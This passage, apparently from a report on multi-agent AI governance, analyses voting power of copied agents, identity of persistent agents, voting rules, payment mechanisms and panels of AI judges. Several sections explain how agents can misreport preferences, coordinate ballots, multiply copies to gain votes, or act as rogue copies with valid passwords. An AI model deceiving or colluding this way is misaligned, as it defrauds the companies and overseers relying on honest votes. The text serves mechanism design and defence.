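This fails when voters share costs. If companies A and B both want a change, each gets the full benefit but pays only half the bill for extra copies. A rule that is also safe against such coalitions must give each vote much less influence. With *c* at 0.1 and each voter's chance of favouring a given option between one-third and two-thirds, Wagman and Conitzer's best rule goes against the majority at least 40% of the time as the electorate grows. A fee must also rise with the stakes, since an amount that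 deters cheating on a minor fix won't deter it on a change worth a month's profit.

An institution can reduce the work of registration by checking only some voters. Conitzer and Yokoo describe a procedure for majority votes that asks for proof of identity from just enough winning voters to outnumber the losing side. After a result of ten to four, it checks five of the ten. A participant who votes under several names can prove identity for only one of them. The procedure removes any name for which it receives no proof, then starts again. The authority also has to find and cancel lost or stolen identities, which matters more for agents because anyone who has the key can vote.

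Copying can skew random selection, even though nobody knows in advance who will decide. If the repository draws one of its agents to decide alone, company A's four copies raise the company's chance of deciding from 33% to 54%. Drawing a company first, and then one of its agents, keeps that chance at one-third. Random selection can spread power fairly over time, but only if someone has already decided whom to count.

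### What a copy counts as

Gurney and Morstatter's simulation of copied skills shows how much the count depends on the rules. Sixteen providers each have a route-planning skill, and the simulation makes one exact copy of each. Eight customers post 64 paid tasks, which compete for four computing slots. The simulation runs the same events under three institutions.

| What the copy is | Who owns the copied skill | Who receives the payment | Economic participants at the end |
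|---|---|---|---|
| A new participant | The copy | The copy, for tasks it performs | 40 |
| Licensed capacity | The original provider | The original provider | 24, plus 64 short-lived executors without accounts |
| A successor | The copy | Whichever member of the family performs the task | 40, including 16 successors |

In the third case, a successor inherits its source's standing commitment but not its money. A task given to one family creates one duty that all its members share, and the duty ends for all of them when one member completes the task.

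All 64 tasks succeeded in every run, with identical routes and completion times. But if each provider had a vote, the first institution would have 32 voters and the second would have 16. So a designer has to decide who counts as a voter, because the technical facts don't determine it. In the repository, company A's four copies could count as licensed capacity, which would let them write and test code but not vote, or as successors that share A1's one vote.

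The simulation doesn't show which choice is better. No task failed, so it didn't test what happens when a family breaks a shared duty. The original providers also started with empty accounts, so it made no difference that successors didn't inherit money.

Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations*, argue that when an agent splits, its successors should divide its authority, a general principle that fits the successor option. If each successor received the original agent's full authority, total budgets and voting weight would multiply with every split, even if each successor stayed within its own limits.

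A designer also needs to know when an agent that has changed is still the same voter. Zhao and Zhao (2026), in *Runtime-Independent Persistent Agents*, define a lasting agent by its identity record, its memory and its own code, prompts and tools. Its language model and server are replaceable. In one of their cases, an agent kept its identity, memory and 22 past task records after it moved between two computers, switched from OpenAI's Codex to Anthropic's Claude Code and changed its chat service. On this view, B2 remains the same voter if company B gives it a new model.

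However, having an agent's memory is not enough to qualify as a voter. If company B copies all of B2's files to a second server, both copies have the same name, remember the same reviews and give the same answers about who they are. Zhao and Zhao argue that copying memory does not copy authority, because only the successor that the responsible people have approved may continue as the agent. Their software numbers each handover and rejects work under an old number. In each of five supervised round trips between two different systems, the agent kept its identity and finished its task.

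These tests were small and used simple tasks. More importantly, the guarantee covers only copies that go through the controlled channels. A rogue copy of B2 with working passwords can still act elsewhere, and Zhao and Zhao say the outside service must cancel those passwords or check authority itself to stop it. The repository's vote counter should therefore look up who currently holds company B's vote and ignore how convincingly a program resembles B2.

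### Counting agents in law

Outside a small group like the repository, somebody has to decide which operator is responsible for an agent. The most detailed proposal, by Arbel and colleagues, would create a new kind of legal entity, the algorithmic corporation or "A-corp", which people would own and AI systems would run. It could hold property, make contracts and be sued in its own name.

An AI manager holds each A-corp's secret digital key and uses it to issue limited passes to other agents, such as permission to read network settings or to spend up to $100. A public register lets a bank or customer check a pass and trace the A-corp to its owners. Whatever an agent does with a valid pass counts as the A-corp's act, so the A-corp is the only defendant even if seventeen copies appear for an hour and vanish. It can't avoid liability by blaming a rogue copy.

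Thin identity links an action to a responsible human, but thick identity also requires the law to group agents by their goals. Arbel and colleagues compare the problem to one of identical twins, Anna and Betty, in which Anna gets the blame for whatever either does. If Betty doesn't care about Anna, punishing Anna won't deter her. If each twin is happy as long as one of them succeeds, Anna may confess to protect Betty. The law should treat the twins as two agents in the first case and as one in the second.

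Nobody can yet read an AI system's goals well enough to sort agents this way. Arbel and colleagues expect A-corps to do the sorting themselves. A manager that gives broad powers to an agent with different goals risks losing the A-corp's money, so it has reason to share control only with agents that have the same goals. A-corps that choose badly would run out of money and computing power. The argument rests on an analogy with ordinary companies, and no experiment supports it.

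Arbel and colleagues doubt that market pressure alone would make everyone join. A pedestrian hit by an AI-driven car never had a chance to check its registration, and some customers prefer not to know whom they deal with. Arbel and colleagues would eventually require agents that take significant public actions to have an A-corp, and businesses to check for one.

Arbel and colleagues argue that AI systems would have reason not to set up a new A-corp for every copy, because registration and starting capital cost money and splitting up makes a business harder to run. This seems reasonable for liability, where a new A-corp brings little benefit. It's much less convincing for voting, because if every A-corp had a vote, each new one would give its owner more influence, and the comparison between *V* × Δ*p* and *k* × *c* would apply again. The public record of owners is a better defence, since an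 institution can use it to give all the A-corps with the same owner one vote between them.

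## Choosing a voting rule for conflicting preferences

Once companies A, B and C agree on how many votes each has, they still need a rule that turns the votes into a decision. Suppose their shared library has room for one large project next quarter: a faster importer for bank statements, a tax module or a cleanup of old test code. No test can show which project is right, because the companies want different things. Each company splits its vote equally among its three agents, which rank the projects as follows:

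- A1, A2, A3 and B1: importer, cleanup, tax module
- C1, C2 and C3: tax module, cleanup, importer
- B2 and B3: cleanup, tax module, importer

### Five ways to count the same ballots

*Do Large Language Model Voters Strategize?* (Mousavi Davoudi, Gharagozlou and colleagues, 2026) defines five common voting rules. The rules produce three different winners when applied to these nine ballots.

| Rule | How it works | Count | Winner |
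|---|---|---|---|
| Plurality | Each agent's first choice gets one point | Importer 4, tax module 3, cleanup 2 | Importer |
| Borda | With three options, a first place earns 2 points, a second place 1 and a last place 0 | Cleanup 11, importer 8, tax module 8 | Cleanup |
| Approval | Each agent approves as many options as it likes (here, its top two) | Cleanup 9, tax module 5, importer 4 | Cleanup |
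| Instant-runoff | The option with the fewest first places drops out, its ballots pass to their next choice, and the count repeats | Cleanup drops out, then the tax module beats the importer by 5 to 4 | Tax module |
| Copeland | Every pair of options meets in a majority vote, with 1 point for a win and half a point for a tie | Cleanup 2, tax module 1, importer 0 | Cleanup |

The cleanup beats the importer by five to four and the tax module by six to three. An option that beats every other option head-to-head is called a Condorcet winner. Copeland always elects a Condorcet winner if there is one, but the other four rules sometimes do not.

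If the companies chose a rule after seeing the ballots, A would argue for plurality and C for instant-runoff. *Who Chooses How Preferences Are Aggregated?* (2026) calls the power to make this choice "aggregation-rule authority" and points out that the preferences don't determine which trade-off is right. The companies should therefore agree on the rule before anyone votes.

Builders of agent systems have rarely compared voting rules before choosing one. Zhao, Wang and Peng (2024), in *An Electoral Approach to Diversify LLM-based Multi-Agent Collective Decision-Making*, surveyed 52 systems and found that most let one agent decide or used plurality. They then built GEDI, a module offering several voting rules, and had ten agents running on the same model rank the answers to multiple-choice questions. With GPT-4, following one randomly chosen agent gave 75.6% correct answers on a broad knowledge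 test, while plurality gave 82.5% and the other ranking-based rules 81.9%. Most rules remained accurate until about four of the ten agents were voting at random.

The choice of rule may matter more than these results suggest, because the questions had right answers and all ten agents shared a model, so their rankings had little reason to conflict. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that testing how well rules represent preferences would need different questions. Borda was among the best rules for keeping wrong answers out of the top places, and plurality did poorly at this. That result may also hold for conflicting preferences, and it could matter when the companies mainly want to avoid the worst project.

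### What Arrow's theorem leaves open

The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that no rule for combining rankings can have several properties that all seem reasonable. The theorem applies to a finite group of at least two voters with three or more options. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* lists the conditions, which in plain words are:

- The rule works for any combination of individual rankings.
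- Its result is always a ranking and never goes round in a circle.
- If every voter ranks X above Y, so does the group.
- No single voter's preferences always prevail.
- The group's order of X and Y depends only on how the voters order X and Y, whatever they think of Z.

Majority votes on pairs of options fail the second condition. Suppose A ranks the options X, Y, Z; B ranks them Y, Z, X; and C ranks them Z, X, Y. Then X beats Y, Y beats Z, and Z beats X, each by two to one. With one vote per company, this cycle could easily happen in the repository.

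Plurality fails the last condition. In the vote on the library's next project, the importer wins with four first-place votes. If the tax module weren't on the ballot, C's agents would vote for the cleanup, which would beat the importer five to four. So company A benefits from having the tax module on the ballot even though none of its agents votes for it.

Borda can also let a minority win by adding a similar proposal, a related problem that may be worse for software agents. Suppose five agents prefer the importer to the tax module and four prefer the tax module, so the importer wins a direct vote. The minority then proposes a slightly worse version of the tax module, which everyone ranks just below the original. The original tax module now wins with 13 points, against 10 for the importer and 4 for the worse version. An agent can write such variants with almost no effort, so a repository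 that uses Borda needs limits on copied proposals as well as copied voters.

Arrow's theorem doesn't apply to a choice between two options, where majority rule meets all its conditions. It also doesn't apply to voting rules that use scores, because it covers only rules based on rankings, which show that an agent prefers X to Y but not by how much. But with scores, someone has to decide whether one agent's "8 out of 10" means the same as another's.

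The first condition is also stricter than many decisions require. When the companies decide how many of their 900 weekly hours to reserve for release tests, each probably has a favourite number and likes other numbers less the further they are from it. Such preferences are called single-peaked. The economist Duncan Black showed that majority voting produces a consistent ranking when preferences are single-peaked, at least with an odd number of voters. Morreau (2014) observes in *Notes to Arrow's Theorem* that the preferences in a voting circle therefore can't be single-peaked.

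### Gaining by misreporting

So far the agents have reported their true preferences. Suppose five agents use Borda to decide which of three changes, X, Y or Z, to merge first. Two rank them X, Y, Z and three rank them Y, X, Z. Y wins with 8 points to X's 7.

Suppose one of the two agents that prefer X reports X, Z, Y instead. Y loses a point, the scores tie at 7, and an alphabetical tie-break elects X. The agent gets its first choice by pretending to prefer Z to Y.

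The other agents can do the same. If all five move the main rival to their favorite to the bottom, Y gets 6 points, Z gets 5 and X gets 4. Z then comes within a point of winning, even though every agent actually considers it the worst change.

Under plurality, instant-runoff or Copeland, the two agents that prefer X couldn't have changed this result, because three of the five rank Y first. But the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, from the 1970s, shows that misreporting can work in other cases. It covers every voting rule that doesn't use chance, allows at least three different options to win, and doesn't let one voter always decide. Under any such rule, in at least one situation, some voter can get a result it prefers by misreporting its preferences.

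This theorem has gaps that a designer can use too:

- With two options, an agent in a majority vote can't gain by voting against its own preference.
- A rule can use chance. If software draws one ballot and follows it, an agent's ballot matters only when drawn, so it may as well be honest.
- If preferences are single-peaked, the companies can adopt the middle proposal. Suppose A wants to reserve 300 hours for tests, B 400 and C 700, so the result is 400. C can't raise it by asking for 900, and A can't lower it by asking for 100.
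- A rule can include payments, which the theorem doesn't consider.

The theorem also says nothing about how often misreporting pays or how hard it is to find a misreport that works.

### Is manipulation too hard to compute?

In 1989 John Bartholdi, Craig Tovey and Michael Trick suggested that voters might vote honestly if it were too hard to work out which false ballot would help them. For some voting rules, finding such a ballot is NP-hard.

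The difficulty of computing a strategic ballot offers little protection against programs. It applies to the worst cases as the number of options grows, and most groups choose among only a few. With five options there are 120 possible rankings, and a program that knows the other ballots can try them all almost instantly. Ten options allow only about 3.6 million. A person might not bother to try every ranking when voting on a minor change, but an agent could do it for all thirty changes in a week.

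Voters rarely know exactly how everyone else will vote, so Holliday, Kristoffersen and Pacuit (2024), in *Learning to Manipulate under Limited Information*, studied how well a program can learn to manipulate a vote using partial information. They trained more than 100,000 small neural networks to manipulate eight voting rules in elections with 5 to 21 voters and 3 to 6 candidates. Each network received one voter's preferences and some information about the other voters, such as how many ranked each candidate first, and chose a ranking to submit. The researchers measured how much better the voter did than with an honest ballot.

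Even fairly small networks could easily manipulate Borda. Instant-runoff was much more resistant, although a manipulator who knows every ballot can exploit it quite profitably. Minimax, which elects the option whose worst head-to-head defeat is smallest, and the newer Split Cycle were the most resistant overall. When voters and candidates had positions on a two-dimensional map and voters preferred nearby candidates, even the best networks couldn't learn to profit from manipulating either rule.

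The study also tested the old hope that computational hardness would protect a voting rule from manipulation. Nanson's rule repeatedly removes options with below-average Borda scores, and manipulating it is NP-hard when the number of options can grow. The networks still learned to profit from manipulating it in two of the three models of voters' preferences.

Large networks could manipulate all eight rules in those two models when they knew which candidate would win each head-to-head vote, even without the margins. First-place counts were far less useful, and with six candidates they helped substantially only against plurality. A repository that publishes detailed results every week may therefore help its agents learn to manipulate the next vote.

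These results are a good reason to avoid Borda when agents have a stake in the outcome. They don't show how well any rule resists a company whose three agents coordinate their ballots, because each election had only one manipulator.

### How language models vote

Language models might misreport more or less often than these small networks, and Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues designed a benchmark to measure how often they do. It contains 600 elections with five voters and three to five options. In exactly half of them, the model can get a better result by misreporting its preferences. The model sees the voting rule and the other four ballots. A program tries every possible ballot to find the best one. Four versions of the instructions ask the model to vote sincerely, to get the best result it can, to remember that honest voting matters, or to act as an expert in voting theory.

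The benchmark so far has a design and baselines but no results from language models. In cases where misreporting could help a voter, a randomly chosen ballot improved the result 22% of the time, so a model must beat that rate to show skill at manipulation. Random ballots succeeded most often under instant-runoff (30%) and least often under Borda (13%). It is therefore risky to assume that earlier comparisons between rules still hold. Instant-runoff looked resistant when networks had partial information, but its resistance probably depends on keeping the ballots secret.

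Onami, Takayanagi and colleagues (2026), in *PoliticalSim*, ran elections with 100 simulated voters, seven parties and four small open models. The voters first voted knowing nothing about the others, then saw the totals and voted again. When there was a single seat to win, votes moved towards the leading parties in all four models. Among voters running on Llama 3.1, the spread of support was equivalent to 4.6 equally popular parties in the first vote and 1.5 in the second.

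Some of this was strategic, since many voters left a party that had no chance. But voters also left small parties under proportional representation, where a vote for a small party is less likely to be wasted. The instructions for single-seat elections had mentioned wasted votes, but removing such hints changed little. The models, especially Llama 3.1, seem to have chosen parties partly because other voters supported them.

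In a second experiment in the same work, simulated legislators heard from industries that stood to gain or lose from a bill, then voted on it. Legislators running on Qwen3 supported about 90% of bills when they had heard only from the winners, and about 30% when they had heard only from the losers. They took little account of whether a bill helped or harmed their own districts. If C1 votes like this, even an excellent voting rule won't protect company C, so each company should check its agents' ballots against its own priorities.

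The tendency to follow a poll is a reason to hide the totals until voting closes, but polls can also help. *The Art of Two-Round Voting* (2025) describes votes among 40 AI agents, 32 of which had preferences that depended on the facts. The agents more often reached the decision an informed majority would want when they first held a nonbinding public vote. A trial vote therefore makes sense when the companies don't yet know how a change will affect them. If they already know, it makes sense to hold a single secret vote.

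Agents may not follow a rule's incentives to misreport their preferences or report them honestly. Hoshino, Kitadai and Nishino (2026), in *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?*, studied rules that use ranked lists to pair participants with places, such as pupils with schools. Language-model agents reported their preferences truthfully much more often than people had in comparable experiments. However, one rule under which lying never helps an agent didn't always produce more honesty than another under which it sometimes does.

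Albayaydh and Zhao (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?*, found a sharper difference between models in an auction where the highest bidder pays the second-highest bid. The item was worth 90 to one agent and less to the other two. Over 30 auctions, Llama 4 Scout always bid exactly 90, while Llama 3.1 bid 90 once and otherwise between 75 and 100. The agent that valued the item most won every time, so checking only who won would have missed the difference. If another agent had valued the item at 85 and bid that much, a bid of 75 would have lost. These are small, older models, but the experiment suggests that company B should retest B2's bidding whenever it changes the model.

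### Settling conflicts with payments

A vote usually doesn't measure how much each side cares. Suppose a change is worth 6 computing hours to company A, while B would lose 4 and C would lose 1. A majority would reject it by two to one, although A would gain more than B and C together would lose.

In *The Clarke Tax as a Consensus Mechanism Among Automated Agents*, Ephrati and Rosenschein (1991) proposed that agents settle such conflicts with a payment rule devised by the economist Edward Clarke. Each company's agent reports the value of the change as a positive or negative number, and the change passes if the total is above zero. Here the total is 6 − 4 − 1 = +1, so it passes.

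An agent then pays a tax if its report changed the outcome. The tax equals

(the best total the others could have had without this agent) − (the others' total under the chosen outcome).

Without A's agent, the others would reject the change and have a total of 0. With the change, their total is −5. A therefore pays 0 − (−5) = 5 hours and is still 1 hour better off. B and C pay nothing, because the change would still pass if either of their reports were left out.

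As with the carriers' bids for telephone calls, A's agent gains nothing by lying, because its report doesn't affect the size of the tax. If the change is worth 6 hours to A, reporting 4 would avoid the 5-hour tax but lose the change. If the change were worth only 4.5 hours, reporting 6 would win it but incur the 5-hour tax.

An agent also needs a way to assign a value to each outcome. Ephrati and Rosenschein compared several ways in a toy world where three agents wanted different arrangements of blocks. When agents valued only arrangements that met their goal completely, one agent got everything it wanted and paid a tax of 3. When they instead valued arrangements by the number of moves still needed to reach their goals, the vote chose a compromise one move from each goal, and nobody paid anything. How Company A tells A1 to value partial success could therefore matter as much as the tax.

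The tax has serious weaknesses, and collusion is probably the worst for the repository. Suppose a change is worth 1 hour each to A and B and −5 hours to C. If everyone reports honestly, the total is −3 and the change fails. If A and B both report +10, the total is +15, and it would still be +5 without either one of those reports. Neither report changes the outcome alone, so the change passes and nobody pays the tax.

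The group also can't keep the tax it collects. If B received a share of A's tax in the first example, B could increase that share by reporting −4.9 instead of −4. The change would still pass, but A would pay 5.9 hours. Ephrati and Rosenschein suggest giving the tax to agents outside the voting group. The repository has no such agents, and leaving the hours unused would defeat one of its aims, so the companies might donate them to an outside project.

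A third difficulty is that an agent may not mind paying the tax. The argument for honesty assumes that A1 wants to save hours, but A1 may care only about getting its change merged. The tax should come out of company A's budget, and A has to give its agent a reason to spend carefully. The companies must also reveal what each change is worth to them, which rivals may refuse to do. *Distributed consensus mechanisms for self-interested heterogeneous agents* lists this lack of privacy and the need for a central agent to count the votes as drawbacks.

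The companies could also trade without a tax, with A giving way on one matter in return for help on another. Albayaydh and Zhao had two agents divide two goods that the agents valued differently. Splitting both goods equally would achieve 75% of the best possible total value. With a fixed format for offers, the agents always reached agreement but achieved only 76% to 84% on average, so they missed most of the gains from trade.

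### When the group's judgements contradict each other

Some decisions depend on several questions. Suppose one agent from each company judges whether a change passes its tests and whether its licence is valid, and the repository merges the change only if both are true.

| | Tests pass? | Licence valid? | Merge? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| B1 | Yes | No | No |
| C1 | No | Yes | No |
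| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each agent's judgements are consistent, but by majority vote the group accepts both conditions for merging and still rejects the merge. This inconsistency is called the discursive dilemma, and it can arise even if every agent is honest.

The companies could vote only on the two conditions and let software derive the result. The change would merge although two of the three agents oppose it. They could instead vote only on the merge, but they would reject the change without a majority agreeing on any reason. For the repository, the first method seems better, because a company that loses can see which finding to challenge. But if B1 is sure that the licence is invalid, it has a reason to falsely claim that the tests fail too, since that would block the merge. Software should therefore check the conditions directly wherever it can.

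Contradictory judgements matter more if other people treat the group as a single agent. Interviewed about swarms of AI agents in *Q&A* (Franklin and Rachman, 2026), the philosopher Christian List argues that an organised group can itself be an agent. It must represent its surroundings, have goals and be able to act on them. A company can qualify, but a crowd moving through a square does not. List compares AI systems with companies because both can cause harm for which no individual seems responsible. If the merge above caused damage, B1 and C1 could both say that they had opposed it. The law closes such gaps in responsibility by holding the company itself liable, and A, B and C could agree in advance to share liability for valid group decisions.

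### Matching the rule to the decision

The repository can use different rules for different decisions. With equal votes, A and B can outvote C on a yes-or-no question however the votes are counted. Protecting C therefore requires either a right to refuse changes that break its product or rules that sometimes let a minority decide.

| Decision | Suitable rule | Main precaution |
|---|---|---|
| Merge or reject one change | A majority of companies, plus the consent of any company whose product it would break | Require evidence of the breakage, or every company can block everything |
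| Choose one of several projects | Copeland or Minimax, with secret rankings | Decide in advance what happens if majorities go round in a circle |
| Draw up a list of acceptable projects | Approval | Expect some agents to approve only their favourite |
| Set one number, such as hours reserved for tests | The middle proposal | Check that each company really likes numbers less the further they are from its favourite |
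| Settle small, frequent disputes, such as whose tests run first | Draw a company at random and follow its ballot | Draw companies, so that extra agents don't help |
| Divide computing hours | An auction in which winners don't pay their own bids | Charge the companies and watch for coordinated bids |
| Approve a costly change that affects everyone | A Clarke tax, if the companies trust each other not to collude | Send the tax outside the group |
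| Decide a question that rests on several conditions | A vote on each condition, with software deriving the result | Replace votes with direct checks where possible |

Borda is a reasonable choice when the voters have no stake in the result, for example when outside agents rank proposals for the companies. Plurality has few advantages here beyond simplicity, since agents can rank three projects as easily as they can name one.

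Secret ballots need some protection from whoever collects them. In Albayaydh and Zhao's auction format, each agent sends a coded fingerprint of its bid and reveals the bid later, so software can check that the agent hasn't changed it. The same method would work for rankings.

Ties also need a rule, because they are common with nine voters and more common with three. An alphabetical tie-break made X win in the Borda example, and an agent that knows about this rule can give its proposal a name that starts with A. Drawing lots after the ballots close prevents this.

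## Setting the size and threshold of a panel that judges facts

Whether A1's rewrite damages old test results is a question of fact, so a panel of agents can vote on it, with their votes serving as evidence. The repository's designer has to choose the panel's members and its threshold, the number of approvals a change needs. The companies can still vote separately on whether they want a change that works.

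### Condorcet's jury theorem

The mathematical case for asking several agents comes from the jury theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) states it for a choice between two options, one of them correct. If every voter is right with the same probability, above one half, and independently of the others, the majority of an odd-sized group becomes more likely to be right as the group grows, and the probability approaches 1.

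Take five agents that are each right 80% of the time. Their majority errs when at most two of them are right, which has probability

0.2⁵ + 5 × 0.8 × 0.2⁴ + 10 × 0.8² × 0.2³ = 0.0003 + 0.0064 + 0.0512 ≈ 0.058.

The panel errs 5.8% of the time, compared with 20% for a single agent. Nine such agents would err only 2% of the time.

Aksu (2026) shows in *Odds Law* that when agents are usually wrong, enlarging the panel makes the majority more likely to be wrong. For example, nine independent agents that are each right 40% of the time produce a correct majority only about 27% of the time.

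Independence is the assumption that causes the most trouble. A secret ballot keeps B2's vote from influencing C1's, but both agents may still have read the same misleading comment in the code. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls such shared influences common causes, and they usually make voters right or wrong together.

Suppose a model judges changes correctly 95% of the time on the four-fifths that are easy, but only 20% of the time on the rest, which are tricky. Its overall accuracy is 80%, as in the first example. But a majority of five copies is right about 81% of the time instead of 94%, because voting raises accuracy on the easy changes and lowers it on the tricky ones. With a very large number of copies, the majority is right on every easy change and wrong on every tricky one, so accuracy falls back to 80%. *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026)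 gives the general result that, as samples from one model multiply, the accuracy of the most common answer approaches the share of questions on which the model's most likely answer is correct.

### How many votes a panel is worth

A simple formula shows how much shared errors cost. If each vote has variance *v* and any two agents' errors have correlation φ, the average of *k* votes has variance (*v*/*k*) × (1 + (*k* − 1)φ). The average of *m* independent votes has variance *v*/*m*. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of votes, which is how many independent voters would carry as much information as the panel:

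*m* = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)φ)

If φ is 0, the panel is worth *k* independent votes, and if φ is 1, it is worth one. The difference is large even for small panels. *Unanimously Bullish* (2026) had three models predict share prices and found an error correlation of 0.96, so the three were worth 1.03 independent votes. Their majority was right 59.9% of the time, whereas independent models with the same individual accuracy would have reached 64.9%.

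*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) applied the formula to nine models from seven model families. The models judged 1,000 items from each of three datasets. In two datasets, they decided whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. In the third, they chose the better of two explanations. Each item had labels from 100 people, and the most common label counted as correct. Kohli also tested the models on 1,000 pairs of chatbot answers for which the better answer was known.

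On the first dataset, the average correlation between two models' errors was 0.391, which gives

9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 9 / 4.128 ≈ 2.18.

The other tasks gave similar values:

| Task | Effective votes | Panel accuracy | Best single model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relations between sentences, first dataset | 2.18 | 72.0% | 71.8% |
| Relations between sentences, second dataset | 2.35 | 77.7% | 84.2% |
| Better of two explanations | 2.48 | 88.7% | 91.2% |
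| Better of two chatbot answers | 1.99 | 92.7% | 95.5% |

The best single model matched or beat the panel every time. On the first dataset, a panel of independent models with the same error patterns would have been about 94% accurate, so shared errors lowered the panel's accuracy by 22 percentage points. All nine models were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, but fewer than one would be expected if their errors were independent. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time.

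Kohli tried several remedies without much success. Changing the wording of the instructions or the randomness of the answers made almost no difference, and asking models to reason step by step raised the correlation to 0.456. Giving more accurate models more weight, which a repository could also do through delegation, barely helped. The most successful stable method recovered about 11% of the lost accuracy. Adding models would not help much either, because five were already equivalent to 1.96 independent votes, and at a correlation of 0.391 even an unlimited panel would be equivalent to only 1/0.391, or about 2.6.

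Some of these "errors" are debatable, because people disagreed about many of the sentences. But even on the 179 items where at least 80% of people agreed, the nine models were equivalent to only 2.67 independent votes. The models mostly date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may have different correlations. Kohli also warned that code review might differ from these tasks. In a study of judges that read code, described below, the average correlation was 0.28, which makes seven judges equivalent to about 2.6 independent votes.

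A panel with a low effective number of votes can still be useful. *SynthAVE* (2026) combined 21 judges, made from different models and prompts, to check product information for online shops. The judges were equivalent to only about 2.6 independent votes, but together they outperformed every individual judge. The formula measures how much the members repeat one another, but whether the panel beats its best member also depends on how much better that member is than the others. A company can identify its best agent only by testing its agents on cases with known answers, so a panel may still be the safer choice when no such cases exist.

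### Why more agents stop helping

Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, use a model with one shared influence to work out how much error remains in a very large panel. Each agent *i* has a score

*Z*ᵢ = √ρ × *W* + √(1 − ρ) × εᵢ.

*W* is a random number that all the agents share, representing something like how misleading a change looks, and εᵢ is a random number specific to agent *i*. Both follow the standard normal distribution, and ρ is the correlation between any two agents' scores. An agent with accuracy *p* votes correctly if its score is below Φ⁻¹(*p*), the value below which a share *p* of the distribution lies.

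As the panel grows, the agents' individual luck averages out, but *W* stays the same for everyone. The majority of an infinitely large panel is wrong exactly when *W* is greater than Φ⁻¹(*p*)/√ρ. The remaining error is therefore

Φ(−Φ⁻¹(*p*)/√ρ),

where Φ(*x*) is the share of the bell curve below *x*. With accuracy 0.8 and correlation 0.6, this is Φ(−0.84/0.775) = Φ(−1.09), or about 14%. Five such agents err about 16% of the time, so going from five agents to infinitely many removes only two percentage points. One agent alone errs 20% of the time.

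The correlation in this model is between hidden scores, and it is higher than the correlation between the resulting errors. At an accuracy of 0.8, a score correlation of 0.6 corresponds to an error correlation of about 0.37, which is close to Kohli's 0.391. A designer who uses one kind of correlation in a formula meant for the other will get the wrong answer.

Li and Hai then collected 174,384 votes from 28 models on four tasks: checking claims against evidence, checking solutions to maths problems, reviewing code and spotting popular misconceptions. The code task had 357 short programs, 157 of which contained a planted fault that made them fail an official test. Each model judged every item four times, once giving its most likely answer and three times answering with some randomness.

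When the same model voted repeatedly, its scores had a median correlation of 1.00, and a majority of three votes was hardly better than a single vote. Openly available models from different families had an average correlation of about 0.6. Larger panels of different models helped somewhat on three tasks. In code review, the loss (the share of good programs rejected plus the share of faulty ones accepted) fell from 0.53 to 0.46 as the panel grew from 3 to 25 members. But in maths, the loss rose slightly from 0.90 to 0.92, probably because many of the smaller models were little better than chance.

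The evidence is mixed on whether models from different companies make less correlated errors. In *SynthAVE*, the error correlation was 0.53 within model families and 0.34 across them. In Kohli's study the difference was only about 0.05, and each of the three most similar pairs combined models from different companies. Li and Hai found no clear difference after allowing for the models' ability. Strong models may fail on the same questions, so it makes more sense to measure which agents fail together than to choose them by company.

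### Choosing the number of approvals

A majority is only one possible threshold. A panel that checks code can reject a good change or accept a bad one, and these mistakes are rarely equally serious. Rejecting a good change might delay a release by a day, while accepting a bad one might corrupt customers' accounts.

Li and Hai measure the loss of a rule as

(share of good changes rejected) + κ × (share of bad changes accepted).

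The weight κ is the loss from accepting a bad change divided by the loss from rejecting a good one, multiplied by the ratio of bad changes to good ones. If half of all changes are bad, κ is the ratio of the two losses.

Suppose five independent agents each approve good changes with probability 0.8 and bad ones with probability 0.25. The last column shows results for the same agents when their scores have a correlation of 0.6.

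| Approvals needed | Good changes rejected | Bad changes accepted | Loss, κ = 1 | Loss, κ = 4 | Loss, κ = 4, correlated agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.03% | 76.3% | 0.76 | 3.05 | 2.14 |
| 2 | 0.7% | 36.7% | 0.37 | 1.48 | 1.43 |
| 3 | 5.8% | 10.4% | **0.16** | 0.47 | 1.01 |
| 4 | 26.3% | 1.6% | 0.28 | **0.33** | 0.76 |
| 5 | 67.2% | 0.1% | 0.67 | 0.68 | **0.67** |

With equal weights, three approvals are best. When a false acceptance weighs four times as much, four approvals lose 0.33 and three lose 0.47.

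The best threshold moves because a merge requires higher odds that the change is good when κ is 4 than when it is 1. As Aksu shows, an independent approval multiplies these odds by the approval rate for good changes divided by the rate for bad ones, here 0.8/0.25 = 3.2. By the same reasoning, a rejection multiplies them by 0.2/0.75, or about 0.27. Three approvals and two rejections therefore multiply the odds by 3.2³ × 0.27², or about 2.3, which is enough to justify a merge when κ is 1 but not when it is 4. Four approvals and one rejection multiply the odds by about 28, which is enough in both cases.

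The share of bad changes matters as much as the costs. If one change in five is bad, there is one bad change for every four good ones. A false acceptance that costs four times as much as a false rejection then gives κ = 4 × ¼ = 1, and three approvals are best again. A company that considers only the cost of a bad merge may therefore set the threshold too high.

Correlation can also change the best threshold. In the last column, the best rule requires all five agents to approve, and its loss is still twice the lowest loss for independent agents. Four approvals out of five multiply the odds that a change is good by only about 2.7, because the agents often approve the same bad change. All five approve a bad change about 5% of the time, compared with 0.1% if they were independent.

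Using real votes, Li and Hai measured approval rates and correlations on half of the items and tested the resulting thresholds on the other half. They used five values of κ from ¼ to 4 and multiplied the losses by 100.

| How they set the threshold | Average loss |
|---|---|
| Simple majority | 60.25 |
| Costs and approval rates, assuming independence | 52.50 |
| Costs, approval rates and measured correlations | 50.77 |

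Weighting the two kinds of mistake by severity reduced the loss by 7.75 points, about 82% of the total improvement, and adding the correlations reduced it by another 1.73. This is encouraging for small repositories, because approval rates are much easier to estimate than correlations. But the correlations changed the chosen threshold in 41% of cases, so they are worth including when there is enough data. The test items came from the same four datasets as the measurements, so the gains could be smaller on new kinds of changes.

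Choosing a better threshold also can't make a good panel out of one model's repeated votes. The total improvement over majority voting was about 2% for these panels, compared with about 20% for the others.

### Reading a split vote

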